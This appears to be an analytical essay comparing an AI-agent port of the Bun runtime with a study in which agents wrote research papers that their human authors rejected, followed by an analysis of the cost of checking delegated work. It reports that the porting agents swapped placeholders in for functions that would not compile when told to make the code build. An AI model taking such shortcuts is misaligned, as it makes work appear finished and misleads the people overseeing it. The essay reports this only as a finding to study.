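Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks on some systems. The suite was in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026) considers this crucial, because the agents could check for themselves whether the new program behaved like the old one. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once it passed every test on every supported system, with no tests skipped or deleted.

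For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the agents' work and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code undid one another's changes. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they substituted placeholders for some of the functions that would not compile. The result was good, but it depended on these corrections, so it is not end-to-end completion in the sense used here.

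Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting its model favourably. Outsiders can check some of his account. Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the new version of Bun, as Sumner had claimed. But Sumner does not report giving an older model the same job with the same supervision, so it is unclear how much of the port's success was due to Fable 5.

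### Two rejected research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how language models take on different personas and how to control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the character of the tabular data a model receives. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

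The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate computing credit and internet access. Both agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran many experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators surveyed by the researchers had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

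The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable, but the agents gave up on them after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own review process never recommended accepting a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to try a substantially different approach.

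A reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected these papers, so their rejection does not show that agents can already recognise good research and only lack the ability to produce it. The researchers acknowledge that they would need some good papers to test this.

People intervened three times. They fixed a fault in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to make the papers easier to read. They did not tell the agents how to answer the research questions. In a further run on the second question, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness failed in similar ways, although it found a more realistic dataset.

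The study used only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The scores were low enough that these biases probably didn't decide the outcome. It matters more that the researchers have not yet tested stronger models. They could not use Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

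### Why one project succeeded

The two projects differ in more than the type of work.

| | Port of Bun | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, with one further run on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Goal | The same program in another language | A publishable answer to an open question |
| Main check | Automatic tests | Judgement of the original authors |
| Human help | Supervision for most of 11 days | Three interventions in the main runs |
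| Model usage | About $165,000 | Under $1,500 per question in the main runs |
| Outcome | Passed every test and went into use | Both papers rejected |

More money alone would probably not have saved the papers, since the Opus agents left over half of their budgets unspent. The harness and the model are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in earlier work by some of the same researchers, an agent using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a similar setup built and released an iPhone app by itself.

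Supervision is harder to rule out. When Bun's agents took a shortcut, Sumner noticed and changed the process, but nobody told the research agents that they were abandoning ideas too early. A useful follow-up would give them a supervisor who could correct such habits without suggesting answers. If the papers improved greatly, the agents would have been missing general judgement about how to run a project; otherwise, the difficulty would lie in the research itself.

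The clarity of the goal probably mattered too. Whenever the new version of Bun behaved differently from the old one, the failing test showed the agents where to look. A failed experiment gave the research agents much less guidance, because the idea could have been wrong or the experiment could have been too small. They usually assumed the idea was wrong.

Some problems remain hard for models even when their solutions can be checked automatically. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) cites OpenAI's tests on research engineering problems that had each taken its staff more than a day. As of March 2026, the best model solved 8.33% of them on the first attempt. Newer models may do better. Because these were engineering problems, a vague goal, such as writing a publishable paper, cannot explain most of the failures.

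### When checking costs more than the work

Whether an improvement is useful also depends on how long people spend checking the agent's work. Suppose an engineer would need *t* hours to do a job and *r* hours to check an agent's attempt. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the engineer does the job by hand. Delegating then takes the engineer *r* + (1 − *p*)*t* hours on average, so it saves time only if *p* is greater than *r*/*t*.

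The table applies this to a four-hour job and a new release that raises the success rate from 50% to 80%.

| Time to check | Success rate needed to save time | Average time with the old release | Average time with the new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 3 hours | 75% | 5 hours | 3 hours 48 minutes |

In both cases, the new release takes 72 minutes less than the old one. The old release was already worth using when checking is quick. If checking takes three hours, the new release makes delegation worthwhile for the first time, but it saves only 12 minutes over doing the job by hand. The user might call this a qualitative improvement and still choose to do the work manually.

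A reliable automatic test makes *r* very small, so an agent that usually fails can still be useful. The tests in SWE-bench Verified only partly reduce *r*, because a maintainer must still read the code. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed. In research, *r* can be very large. Kirgis and colleagues say that a thorough review takes an expert days. This may be one reason why, in Naam's analysis, the research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate have grown more slowly than was forecast from METR's mostly self-checking tasks.

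Companies can also reduce *r* by checking less carefully. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%.

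Public AI projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. But "fleet operators" had the lowest review rate, which fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

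He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence that lighter review did not cause a sudden drop in quality. Reversals do not capture defects that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. The number of merged pull requests is also a poor measure of a new model, because a company can raise it by approving more of them without reading them closely.
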